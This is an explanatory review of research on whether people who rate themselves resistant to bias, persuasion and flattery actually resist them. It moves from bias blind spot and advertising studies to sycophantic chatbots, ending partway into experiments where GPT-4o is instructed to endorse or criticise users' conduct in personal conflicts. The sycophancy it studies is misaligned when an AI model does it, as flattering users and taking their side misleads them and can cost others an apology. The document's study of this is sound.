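Scopelliti and colleagues also used the scale to test whether high scorers simply flatter themselves. They asked 156 people to compare themselves with others at two easy tasks, using a computer mouse and copying and pasting text, and two hard ones, programming and juggling. High scorers rated themselves higher than low scorers did at the easy tasks but lower at the hard ones, whereas simple self-flattery should have raised their ratings at all four. The researchers think high scorers focus on how well they can do a task themselves and forget that other people find it just as easy or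 hard.

Blind-spot scores also had almost no correlation with narcissism (0.04) and only a weak one with self-esteem (0.15). But high scorers were more likely to claim familiarity with names and topics on lists that included invented ones, which looks like self-flattery. The scale probably measures self-flattery only partly.

### Do people who feel less biased make fewer errors?

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) examined six reasoning biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. They asked people how prone they and others were to each bias, and also gave them problems that reveal it. According to Mandel and colleagues, people's bias on the problems was generally unrelated to their blind spot (how much less biased they rated themselves than others), both overall and for the same bias, so people who thought themselves unusually resistant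 to anchoring were no less affected by it.

West and colleagues found that people who did better on measures of ability and reflective thinking had a larger blind spot, meaning that they were more inclined to think themselves less biased than others. A *New Yorker* article misread this as showing that clever people are more biased, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*.

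Scopelliti and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on one measure, the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer (r = −0.23). Mandel and colleagues gave the same blind spot items to 653 people along with a short reasoning test, and those who reasoned better had larger blind spots (r = 0.20). This suggests that the disagreement doesn't arise because Scopelliti's scale consists mostly of social biases. Mandel and colleagues found the same correlation in a second experiment with a different set of biases. Their reasoning test is also better evidence than the college entrance scores that people reported from memory in the earlier studies.

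To test actual decision-making, Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six sets of problems. Some tested whether people could ignore money they had already spent, and others tested whether the wording of a choice swayed them. Correlations between performance and the blind-spot score ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. All slightly favoured people who felt less biased, but none were statistically significant. With 100 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction, so the results rule out a strong link between feeling unbiased and deciding well, but not a modest one.

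Mandel and colleagues ran a test much like the one needed to check self-rated resistance to flattery. They randomly assigned each of their 404 participants to answer one of two versions of a problem. In anchoring problems, for example, researchers typically give one group a high number and the other a low one. The difference between the two groups' average answers measures the bias. The team then checked whether this difference was smaller among people who claimed to be less prone than others to that bias. This comparison corresponds to the coefficient *d* in the equation for self-ratings and flattery, with the version of the problem in place of exposure to the chatbot.

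The size of people's blind spot was not significantly related to how biased they were on five of the six biases, including anchoring. On the sixth, the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities seem better, people with a larger blind spot were less biased. This is weak evidence, because if none of the six relationships were real, at least one test would still be significant about a quarter of the time. People who reasoned better were less biased on three of the problems and also had larger blind spots, but their smaller bias did not explain their larger blind spots.

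### Taking advice

Scopelliti and colleagues also asked whether people with large blind spots ignore advice. They had 178 people guess the weights of 30 household objects from pictures and dimensions. After each guess, participants saw what they took to be another participant's guess and could revise their own. The weight they gave to this advice is the share of the distance they moved towards it:

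weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 10 kilograms, sees an adviser's guess of 20 and settles on 12 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. People with blind-spot scores one standard deviation below average gave advice a weight of 0.22, and people one standard deviation above average gave it 0.16, so both groups largely ignored it.

In this experiment, people who felt less biased than others were in fact less swayed by another person's estimate. But taking some account of another person's estimate usually improves accuracy, so their resistance was not obviously a strength. The experiment offered no bad advice, so it could not show whether they were good at rejecting bad advice while accepting good advice. A habit of discounting other people could even make matters worse with a chatbot that takes the user's side. The user may already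 agree with the chatbot, so the habit could lead them to dismiss a friend who says they are wrong without making them any more skeptical of the chatbot.

### Gaining from training

In their last experiment, Scopelliti and colleagues tested whether people with large blind spots learn less from training. After filling in the blind-spot scale, 297 people read either a short lesson on the fundamental attribution error or an unrelated article. People make this error when they attribute someone's behavior to character even though the situation explains it better, for instance when they think someone is an anxious person because they are nervous before a bungee jump. Participants then answered nine questions designed to elicit the error. The lesson reduced errors, but less so among people with high blind-spot scores, and above a score of 2.55 its effect was no longer statistically significant. Scopelliti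 and colleagues concluded that feeling unbiased is a barrier to improvement.

Their published coefficients reveal something else, which they don't discuss:

expected errors = exp(1.81 − 0.57(lesson) − 0.15(score) + 0.15(lesson × score))

The lesson counts as 1 for people who read it and 0 for the others. Working this out for a score about one standard deviation below average and one about the same distance above it gives the following figures. (The coefficients fit the reported average of 4.17 errors only with raw scores, although the published table describes the scores as centred on their average.)

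| Blind-spot score | Errors without the lesson | Errors with the lesson | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Without the lesson, people who felt less biased than others made fewer errors, a statistically significant difference, so their confidence had some basis for this bias. The lesson brought everyone to the same level, so people who felt less biased gained less partly because they had fewer errors to correct.

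Scopelliti and colleagues could still be right that high scorers took less notice of the lesson. High scorers could have improved further, since they still made 3.5 errors out of nine. If the lesson had cut their errors by the same proportion as low scorers', they would have made about 2.6. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and it tested only one bias.

### Is the difference between two ratings a good measure?

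Subtracting one rating from another can magnify measurement error. If two ratings have equal spreads, the same reliability *r*, and a correlation of *c*, the reliability of their difference is (*r* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). For example, two ratings with a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 produce a difference with a reliability of only 0.5. Scopelliti and colleagues avoided most of this problem by averaging 14 differences, which is why their scores were fairly stable over eight days.

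A stability of 0.80 is good enough for comparing groups but leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.95, so the margin of error on an individual's score is about 0.8 points. Someone who scores 1.5, close to the average, could have a true score from 0.7 to 2.3, and more than half of all people fall in that range.

A bigger problem is that the same score can mean different things. The score is the gap between how biased people rate themselves and how biased they rate others, so a person who rates themselves 2 and others 4 gets the same score as someone who rates themselves 4 and others 6, although only the first claims to be nearly free of bias. In the first experiment by Mandel and colleagues, people who reasoned better had larger blind spots mainly because they rated themselves as less biased; in the second, it was mainly because they rated others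 as more biased. People's ratings of themselves would be easier to interpret than the gap as a predictor of who resists flattery.

Mandel and colleagues also suspect that the questionnaires help create the gap. Participants read that psychologists have found a tendency in people, then rate how strongly the average person shows it. A high rating of the average person may just repeat what they read, but they have read nothing about themselves in particular. Consistent with this, 74% of participants in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, but they should do so even without this effect, because participants differ from one another and the average person is the same for all of them.

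Pronin and colleagues had reduced this pressure in their second survey by writing that "some people" show each tendency, and the students still rated their classmates as more biased than themselves. The questionnaires may therefore exaggerate the gap without being its only cause.

### From reasoning biases to flattery

The reasoning problems in these experiments differ from flattery because nobody is trying to please the participant. People also have some experience of flattery in daily life. They may remember buying a coat because a shop assistant said it looked good on them, but few have ever learnt that an irrelevant number distorted one of their estimates. Self-ratings could therefore be more informative about flattery than about anchoring.

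How well people judge their own resistance to flattery may depend on the form the flattery takes. If people overlook biases because introspection finds no trace of them, they should judge their response to open praise more accurately than their response to softened criticism or one-sided facts. Someone told that their poem is brilliant can notice the compliment and the pleasure it gives, but they have no such cue if the chatbot merely leaves out the poem's faults.

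Naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they really are, may also make a chatbot's bias harder to notice when it agrees with the user. People suspect bias in others who disagree with them, and a sycophantic chatbot rarely disagrees. When it takes a user's side in a quarrel, it will seem to that user to have understood the quarrel correctly.

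## Advertisements: does confidence in one's own defences help?

Most of the research on the bias blind spot compared people who already felt more or less biased than others, so it can't show whether the feeling itself makes a difference. Some advertising and persuasion researchers have come closer to testing this by changing how vulnerable people feel and then measuring how they respond to a message.

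### Teaching people to spot fake experts

Advertisers often present actors as experts. An actor who plays a doctor on television recommends a medicine, or one from a police series recommends a burglar alarm. Journalists sometimes treat actors as experts too. In January 2001, a CNBC presenter asked Martin Sheen, who played the American president in a television drama, for his views on real presidential pardons.

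Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tested a short lesson on resisting advertisements that appeal to authority. Sagarin and Cialdini also describe the work in a chapter of Knowles and Linn's *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004). The lesson taught students to reject an advertisement unless the authority in it was real, rather than someone dressed up as one, and was an expert on the product.

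In the first study, the team randomly assigned 241 students at Arizona State University to read either six pages about this rule or six about colour and tone in advertising. Both texts discussed the same six magazine advertisements. The students then rated six new advertisements, three with real experts and three with fake ones, on measures such as how likely they would be to choose the brand and whether the advertiser was trying to control the audience inappropriately.

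The published test statistics give approximate standardised effect sizes, assuming the two groups were equal in size:

| Advertisements | Effect of the lesson on perceived manipulation | Effect of the lesson on persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| With fake experts | 0.36 higher | 0.27 lower |
| With real experts | 0.47 lower | 0.53 higher |

All four effects were statistically significant. The lesson improved students' discernment, meaning they rejected more of the bad advice while still accepting the good. But it raised trust in real experts more than it lowered trust in fake ones, so the six advertisements became more persuasive overall.

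Students might have rated the advertisements as they did simply because the experimenters had just told them which kind was bad. The second study, with 130 students, tested for this. The lesson again widened the difference in persuasiveness between advertisements with real and fake experts (p = 0.002), but its effect on perceived manipulation was not quite significant (p = 0.06). One to four days later, a research assistant posing as a representative of the campus newspaper visited the students' psychology classes and asked for opinions on a new insert containing one advertisement with a real expert and one with a fake. Students who had taken the lesson still distinguished between the two more than the others did.

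This is better evidence than the laboratory ratings, because the students had no obvious reason to connect the newspaper survey with the lesson. But the result only just reached significance (p = 0.050), and the published statistics imply that it is based on about 53 of the 130 students. Both studies also measured what students said about the advertisements and brands, not what they bought.

### Showing people that they have been fooled

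Sagarin and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce gullibility, which proved harder than reducing misplaced scepticism. This may be because students accepted the rule but thought only other people fell for fake experts, so they had little reason to check their own reactions.

The third study therefore compared two ways of telling students that they were vulnerable. One version of the lesson simply asserted that people are vulnerable to deceptive advertisements. In the other, students first wrote down how convincing they found an advertisement with a fake expert. The lesson then referred them back to their answers and told them that they had been fooled if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing. A control group received neither version.

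The students who were confronted with their own answers resisted deceptive advertisements most. Just telling students that people are vulnerable helped much less. Similarly, most of Pronin, Lin and Ross's students stood by their self-ratings after reading about the better-than-average effect. Readers can easily see themselves as exceptions to a general statement about people, but this is harder when the evidence is an answer they have just written down.

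Sagarin and colleagues concluded that a lesson in resistance is likely to succeed if it convinces people both that the source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that such manipulation works on them personally. The unfairness gives them a reason to object, and their own vulnerability gives them a reason to be on guard.

If this is right, feeling invulnerable makes people easier to deceive, and taking that feeling away helps them resist. But the two versions of the lesson didn't differ only in how vulnerable they made students feel. Students who looked back at their own answers also got feedback on a worked example, which may have taught them to apply the rule better. Some may have been annoyed at being fooled and paid closer attention to the next advertisement. To isolate the effect of the belief, researchers would need to give two groups the same practice and the same feedback about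 the advertisement, but tell only one group that they had been fooled.

The demonstration also relied on the inference that students who found an advertisement fairly convincing had been swayed by the supposed expert. That may have been wrong for some students, who could have been convinced because the product looked useful, without paying any attention to the expert. Like Maria after her quarrel, these students could not know what they would have thought if the expert had not been there. The demonstration could therefore persuade students that they were vulnerable without showing that each of them was.

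The first condition, seeing the manipulation, may be harder to meet for flattery than for advertising. Sagarin and Cialdini cite research showing that people tend to believe flattery and like those who offer it, but that flattery can backfire when it obviously serves some other purpose. A salesperson's motive for praising a customer's taste is obvious, but a chatbot that praises a business plan isn't visibly selling anything, even though its developer may benefit if the user comes back.

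The rule for spotting fake experts also has no direct equivalent for flattery. Readers can often check whether an actor is a doctor. To tell whether a chatbot's praise is excessive, users need some idea of how good their work is, and many ask the chatbot because they don't know. Lessons for chatbot users therefore have to teach something other than checking credentials.

### Confidence and the choice of what to read

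Confidence can also affect which messages people see. In *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, Albarracín and Mitchell (2004) studied defensive confidence, the belief that one can defend one's opinions against attack. They expected people with more of it to be more willing to read arguments against their own views, and therefore more likely to change their minds.

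The questionnaire has 12 items, such as "I could stand by my ideas in front of anybody", which people rate from 1 (not at all characteristic of me) to 5 (extremely characteristic). Among 225 University of Florida students, the average answer was about 3.7 after reversing the negatively worded items, so most felt fairly well defended. Scores were stable over two weeks (r = 0.83). They correlated more strongly with how readily people form opinions (r = 0.46) than with verbal intelligence (r = 0.14).

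In the first experiment on reading choices, 40 students said how much they would like to read texts for and against abortion and euthanasia. In the next, 75 students imagined writing a letter about a past experience. Half recalled a time when they were sure they were right and felt nothing could change their mind, while the other half recalled a time when they felt anything could change it. Both groups then chose between texts on abortion.

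The last experiment also measured changes in attitude. The team gave 193 students the questionnaire at the start of the semester. Later that semester, the students reported their attitudes to abortion and received two texts with strong arguments, one for each side. They tore out the text they didn't want, read the other and reported their attitudes again.

The table gives correlations for students with high and low confidence. In the first four rows, a high correlation means students strongly preferred texts on their own side. In the last row, it means students who favoured abortion more than others beforehand tended to do so afterwards too.

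| Correlation between initial attitude and | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred text on abortion (40 students) | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Preferred text on euthanasia (40 students) | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Preferred text on abortion, after the letter (75 students) | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Text on abortion actually read (193 students) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Attitude after reading (193 students) | 0.37 | 0.70 |

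Confident students were more willing to read the other side in all three experiments. In the second, students were randomly assigned to recall feeling confident, so the letter must have caused the difference in preferences. But it may have made students feel that they were right about the issue, as well as able to defend their view.

The evidence that confidence led to more attitude change is weaker, because it comes only from the last experiment, which measured confidence instead of changing it. A lower correlation between attitudes before and after shows that students' positions relative to one another changed more, but not that they moved towards the text they had read. The two attitude questionnaires also used different questions, to stop students from repeating their earlier answers. Once Albarracín and Mitchell took into account which text each student had read, the difference between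 confident and unconfident students was no longer significant. This fits their explanation, but its direct test fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

Among students who read a text opposing their view, however, those with low confidence ended up 1.66 points closer to the text's position, on a seven-point scale, than those with high confidence. Confident students therefore seem to have resisted an opposing text better once they read it, even though they were more likely to choose one. This comparison isn't randomised. Unconfident students who chose to read the other side may already have had doubts, which would have made them easier to persuade.

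How these two effects can combine is easiest to see in a simple equation:

average change = share who read the opposing text × change among those who read it

Suppose that 60% of confident people read an opposing text and move by 1 point on average, while 30% of unconfident people read one and move by 1.5 points. Everyone else reads a text on their own side and doesn't move. The confident group then moves by 0.6 points on average and the unconfident group by 0.45. In this invented example, confident people are right that they resist arguments better, but they change their minds more on average because more of them read the opposing text.

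Changing one's mind after reading strong arguments may also be good. Albarracín and Mitchell deliberately used strong texts, and they expect confident people to resist weak ones. They found that confident people were more open to the other side, but did not show that they were more easily misled.

### Why flattery may be different

Both parts of this could work differently for flattery. The students chose which text to read, but people who use a chatbot for advice may receive flattery unasked. Confidence would then have less effect on whether they encounter flattery than on how they respond to it, for example whether they ask the chatbot for the other side. Confident people may feel no need to ask. But if they are more willing to hear from people who disagree with them, they may come across more opinions that correct the chatbot's. People who doubt their defences may prefer a chatbot that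 agrees with them, just as the unconfident students preferred texts that agreed with them.

Confident people may also lose their advantage once they encounter the message, if it agrees with them. In *Resistance to Persuasion*, a review of the field, Albarracín and Karan (2022) explain that resistance arises when a message contradicts an attitude a person already holds, which prompts them to look for faults in the message. A chatbot that says the user was right to be angry doesn't contradict the user, so even someone very good at arguing back may not do so.

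One common way of resisting persuasion could be useless against AI flattery. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, describe how people remind themselves that they are too confident in their opinions for anything to change their minds. This may help against a politician from another party. But a chatbot's flattery reinforces the user's opinions instead of challenging them, and a reminder of how sure they are does the same.

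### Do questionnaires of self-rated resistance predict persuasion?

Defensive confidence is a belief about winning arguments. In another chapter of Knowles and Linn's book, Briñol, Rucker, Tormala and Petty measured self-rated resistance more directly. Their Resistance to Persuasion Scale has 16 items, including "It is hard for me to change my ideas" and, scored in reverse, "My opinions fluctuate a lot". When other researchers gave it to 376 students at Ohio State University, the average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the middle. People may be more willing to say that they can defend their opinions than that they rarely change them.

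Briñol and colleagues tested whether scores predict persuasion by asking students to read an editorial in favour of a new foster care programme. They also measured how much the students enjoyed thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People low in this trait tend to put less effort into evaluating a message and rely more on simple cues.

Another experiment changed how resistant to persuasion students believed they were. Students answered a personality questionnaire on a computer, with extreme statements chosen to steer their answers. For example, to make students see themselves as easy to persuade, the researchers asked whether they agreed that they had never changed the way they see something, a claim most people would reject. The computer then displayed false feedback describing some students as resistant to outside influence and able to defend their views, and others as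 flexible, open-minded and willing to consider other people's opinions. Afterwards, all the students received a persuasive message.

The table gives average attitudes after the message, with higher numbers meaning more agreement with it.

| Experiment and group | Believed they were easy to persuade | Believed they were resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings, students who enjoy thinking less | 7.14 | 5.30 |
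| Self-ratings, students who enjoy thinking more | 6.28 | 6.93 |
| False feedback, students who enjoy thinking less | 5.62 | 4.17 |
| False feedback, students who enjoy thinking more | 5.13 | 6.54 |

Among students who were less fond of thinking, those who believed they were resistant agreed less with the message, whether they had formed this belief themselves or got it from the computer's false feedback. Both differences were significant. Among students who were fonder of thinking, those who believed they were resistant agreed more, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 for the false feedback).

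Briñol and colleagues suggest that people who see themselves as hard to persuade use that self-image as a shortcut when they think little about a message, and so stay unpersuaded. When they think harder, they may worry that their stubbornness is making them unfair, and overcorrect. This would explain the reversal, but the experiments did not directly measure whether people were correcting for their stubbornness.

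The experiment with false feedback is the better of the two for judging whether the belief matters, because chance determined what students came to believe. It suggests that telling people they are resistant can make them more resistant. But in the sample as a whole, the belief made practically no difference. Averaged across the two kinds of student, agreement was about 5.4 whether students believed they were easy to persuade or resistant.

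The experiment on self-ratings had no unexposed group, so students who consider themselves resistant may have liked the foster care programme less from the start. Assigning false feedback at random avoids this problem. However, telling students they are open-minded might make them rate any proposal more favourably, with or without a message. The samples were also small, with fewer than 40 students in each row of the table.

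An earlier experiment using an editorial that recommended broccoli produced a similar pattern, but it adds little evidence. The students rated their own resistance after reading the editorial, so their reaction to it could have influenced the rating. The published averages for students who paid little attention also contradict the paper's text, apparently because two numbers were swapped.

In both the broccoli and the foster care experiments, some students read strong arguments and others read weak ones. The strength of the arguments did not change how self-rated resistance related to persuasion. Where self-rated resistance predicted anything, it predicted disagreement with strong and weak arguments alike. Students who thought of themselves as resistant therefore showed no sign of being better at telling weak arguments from strong ones.

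If these results carry over to chatbots, self-ratings may be most accurate for people who pay little attention to an answer, such as someone casually asking which of two phones to buy. They may be less accurate for people who think hard about what they read, as many would when asking for advice about a marriage or a serious quarrel. Among them, those who claim to be hard to influence might even be influenced more.

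### Questionnaires built around disagreement

Briñol and colleagues had more consistent results when they asked how people resist. Their Bolster-Counterargue Scale measures how much people bolster, by reminding themselves of the reasons for their own view, and how much they counterargue, by looking for faults in the other view. Students read an advertisement for a department store in one experiment and arguments for a compulsory exam before graduation in another. Those who scored higher on either habit agreed less with the message in both experiments, with standardised coefficients between −0.22 and −0.27, although one of the four coefficients narrowly missed significance.

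In the exam experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts. Those who said they bolster listed more reasons for their own view, and those who said they counterargue tended to list more objections to the exam, so people seem to know something about how they respond to a challenge. But participants in both experiments filled in the scale after the message, so some may have described what they had just done rather than a lasting habit.

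People also seem to know something about how stable their opinions are. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* reports that people who rated their attitudes as more stable did change them less over time on several topics. This is some of the best evidence that such self-ratings can be accurate, but it is about stability over time, not resistance to a particular message.

A person whose opinions rarely change could still be highly susceptible to flattery, because a chatbot that agrees with an opinion helps preserve it. The questionnaires would not reveal this susceptibility. All 12 items on the Bolster-Counterargue Scale are about what people do when someone challenges or disagrees with them, and neither the Resistance to Persuasion Scale nor the defensive confidence questionnaire covers how they respond to praise.

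## Praise from computers that users know to be empty

In a few experiments, researchers tested whether flattery works even on people who can recognise it. They either told people in advance that the praise was meaningless or made the flatterer's motive obvious.

### Praise in a guessing game

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports an early experiment in which 41 students played a guessing game with a computer. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a thesis that adapted the game for children, describes how it worked. Each student thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions before making a guess, which was usually wrong. It then asked the student to suggest a question that would help it identify the animal next time, and responded to the suggestion. The game had twelve rounds.

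The computer praised two of the three groups. Fogg and Nass had told one of these groups several times that the feedback came from comparing them with hundreds of other players, and called this sincere praise. They had told the other group that the feedback was random and unrelated to what the students typed, which made it flattery. The third group received only generic feedback, an invitation to begin the next round.

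The students then rated themselves, the game and the computer on ten-point scales. Compared with the generic-feedback group, students in the flattery group were in a better mood, felt more powerful and thought they had performed better. They also enjoyed the game more and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their answers were similar to those of students who believed the praise was sincere. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, add that students thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one, although the experimenters had said the flattering computer had no way of evaluating them.

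The effect of empty praise is the flattery group's average minus the generic group's. The benefit of knowing that praise is empty is the sincere-praise group's average minus the flattery group's. Fogg and Nass found a clear effect of empty praise and little sign that knowing it was empty helped. But if the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 14 students, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose sincere praise raised students' ratings of their own performance by 1.0 standard deviation and empty praise raised them by 0.5. Knowing that the praise was empty would then have halved its effect, and an experiment of this size would probably have missed that reduction.

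Students who are told that praise is random may also not believe what they are told. However, Chiasson describes related research in which the computer criticised players. Those who had been told the criticism was random dismissed it, while those who thought they deserved it felt worse about themselves and the computer. Players could therefore use the explanation to dismiss unwelcome feedback, but they may have been less inclined to use it to dismiss a compliment.

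### Does experience with computers help?

In an informal survey by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, most people expected experienced computer users to be less likely than novices to treat a computer like a person. The researchers tested this in 2004 with Fogg and Nass's game and found the opposite. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) reports that only experienced users responded to the computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from other people. They tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, felt better afterwards and rated the computer's performance more highly. The flattery did not make them like the computer more, according to Miura and Nittono's *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*.

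Johnson and colleagues relate the result to mindlessness, the idea that people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it. Someone who uses a computer every day may give it little thought, while a novice pays attention to it. But finding a significant effect only among experienced users doesn't establish that the two groups differ, because the effect could be nearly the same size among novices and just miss significance. Researchers have to test the difference itself, which is the same coefficient *d* with experience in place of self-rated resistance. Experience with computers is also different from professional expertise, which might help a user recognise undeserved praise of their work.

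A follow-up by Johnson and Gardner has the same weakness. Sixty students rated texts and ranked survival equipment, then saw a computer's answers and could change their own. Some worked alone, some in a team of people and some in a team that included the computer. The groups differed significantly only after the researchers split the sample by experience, and then only among the 28 experienced students.

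Among experienced students, those who had a computer as a teammate said it had influenced their text ratings less than the others said it had influenced theirs. Johnson and Gardner conclude that the students with a computer teammate were right. However, the researchers describe their measure of actual influence both as how much students changed their answers and as how far their answers were from the computer's. Students with a computer teammate scored higher on this measure, which supports the conclusion under the second description but contradicts it under the first, where a higher score means more influence.

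### Attempts to repeat the result

Miura and Nittono had 60 Japanese students play Fogg and Nass's game and told them all that the feedback was random. One group received mostly praise, another received mostly criticism, and the third received no messages. The researchers excluded ten students who had given extreme answers. The table compares the averages of the praise and no-message groups.

| Measure | Praise | No messages |
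|---|---|---|
| Calmness (3 to 12) | 8.59 | 7.25 |
| Liking for the computer (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 4.58 |
| Rating of own performance (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 4.19 |
| Rating of the computer's performance (1 to 10) | 3.43 | 4.31 |
| Further animals the student offered to enter data about | 4.65 | 3.55 |

Only the difference in calmness was significant, so the study did not repeat most of Fogg and Nass's result, but this is not strong evidence against it. The published averages imply that 17 students received praise and 20 received no messages. With so few students, the results are compatible with praise lowering students' ratings of their own performance by about 0.5 standard deviations, raising them by about 0.9, or anything in between.

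Miura and Nittono also asked students how far the messages had reflected their performance. Students who were praised gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 10, which could mean that some did not believe the praise was random. But students who received no messages averaged 4.6, so it is unclear what the question measured.

In Miura and Nittono's other experiment, 72 students answered a quiz. Praise again failed to make them like the computer more, and they rated the computer that praised them as less responsible and sensible than one that didn't. Some said the praise was hard to believe or made them angry. Miura and Nittono suspect that it came across as sarcasm. In *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004), people rated their own ability higher after criticism in text, an effect in the opposite direction from Fogg and Nass's. Chiasson found that praise had little effect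 on children, who responded positively with or without it.

Liking a computer is also different from following its advice. When the quiz computer suggested that a student's answer was wrong, praise did not significantly affect whether the student changed it. Miura and Nittono cite a 2008 experiment by Lee in which flattery made people like and trust a computer more but did not make them accept more of its suggestions. A person who enjoys a computer's compliments could therefore be right that the compliments don't affect their decisions. But in both experiments the computer was correcting people, not agreeing with them.

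Nass and his colleagues explained the effect of flattery with a broader theory that people automatically treat computers as social actors. Evidence for that theory has weakened. In one of its founding experiments, a computer taught students some facts, praised its own teaching and asked them to rate it. These students rated it higher than students who gave their ratings on a different computer, as if to be polite. Chiasson reports that all the students denied being polite, which seemed to show that their politeness was unconscious.

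Heyselaar (2023) repeated this experiment with 132 people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and found almost no difference (*d* = −0.03). The original had only ten people in each group. If its result was due to chance, the students who denied being polite were right about themselves. Heyselaar suggests instead that people respond socially only to new technology, and that desktop computers are no longer new. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond socially to computers but those aged 43 to 51 still do.

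According to Heyselaar, people may still respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes the same prediction and adds that chatbots give more social cues than a desktop computer could. None of this tests flattery directly, since people might stop being polite to computers but still enjoy praise from them.

### Flattery from a shop with an obvious motive

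People have a clearer reason to suspect a shop's compliments, because the shop wants their money. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested whether noticing this motive cancels the flattery's effect. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they worked, in one study they gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store, then measured both their instant and their more considered responses to questions about the store. Three days later, they asked the students again what they thought of the store and whether they intended to buy from it.

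On reflection, people discounted the compliments because the motive was obvious, but Jackson explains in *In an Age of Authenticity, Does Insincere Flattery Fit?* that their favourable instant reaction survived alongside the less favourable considered opinion. The abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* describes the instant reaction as the more influential of the two. According to the marketing blog post *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, the instant reaction had more influence after a delay and withstood an attack better.

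Students' first reactions therefore predicted their later opinions and intentions better than the opinions they reached by reflecting. However, the students in the leaflet study only said what they intended to buy. The store was invented, so they could not shop there, and people often don't do what they say they will.

### Correcting an opinion but not the first reaction

Chan and Sengupta's explanation is that people correct the opinion they form deliberately but leave their automatic reaction in place. A simple version is:

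considered opinion = automatic reaction − correction

Suppose Lena would rate a store 5 out of 10 without flattery. The store's flattering leaflet raises her automatic reaction to 7. She sees what the store is trying to do, takes off 2 points and reports a 5. She can truthfully say that the leaflet has not changed her considered opinion. But if she chooses a store in a hurry three days later and makes no correction, she will act on the 7.

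If this is right, self-rated resistance could predict people's considered opinions but not their hurried choices. People who call themselves hard to flatter may make the largest corrections. A researcher who measured only considered opinions would then find that they resist better, even if they were just as likely as other people to choose the store in a hurry. Researchers would have to measure both considered opinions and later choices to find out.

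A simpler explanation for the delayed effect is that people have only one opinion of the store and forget, over three days, why they lowered it. Researchers could test this by reminding half the participants of the store's motive just before they choose. If the reminder removed the effect even from hurried choices, there would be little reason to believe in a separate automatic reaction that survives correction. Chan and Sengupta's account would also be weaker if seeing through the flattery reduced its effect on later choices as much as on considered opinions.

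Asking for instant responses is also an imperfect way to measure automatic reactions. An instant response may be an early stage in forming an opinion, before people have had time to think of the store's motive. People may also be aware of their instant responses. If Lena knows that the compliment pleased her, she could allow for that when she chooses a shop.

The guessing game doesn't quite fit this explanation. Fogg and Nass's students could have corrected their opinions when they filled in the questionnaire, but those who knew the praise was random seem not to have done so. Perhaps they saw nothing to object to, because the praise, though worthless, wasn't an attempt to sell them anything. That would fit Sagarin and colleagues' conclusion about unfair manipulation.

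First reactions don't always favour the flatterer either. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who watched someone else receive an apparently sincere compliment. The observers' considered attitude to the flatterer could be positive, but their spontaneous reaction was less favourable because they compared themselves with the person being complimented. People who are annoyed when others are flattered may therefore learn little about how they will react to being flattered themselves.

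Du and colleagues expect users to respond to a chatbot's flattery much as they would to a person's, even when they recognise it is insincere. The experiments on warnings partly fit this, because warnings change people's opinions of a chatbot more than its influence on them. But Fogg and Nass told their students that the praise was empty, whereas most chatbot users have to judge that for themselves.

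## Chatbots that take the user's side in a personal conflict

When a chatbot takes a user's side in a quarrel, the other person may miss out on an apology, whereas empty praise in a guessing game affects only the player. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this form of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They also checked whether some kinds of people were swayed less than others, but did not ask participants how resistant they thought they were.

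### Imagined and real conflicts

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one conflict, a man reveals his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the poster had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

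In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-turn live chat. To take part, they had to recall something very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they chose minor, ambiguous conflicts so that people's views could shift without causing much distress.

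Participants were randomly assigned to talk to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were told to be polite and empathic.

The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after support than after criticism, with 95% intervals in brackets.

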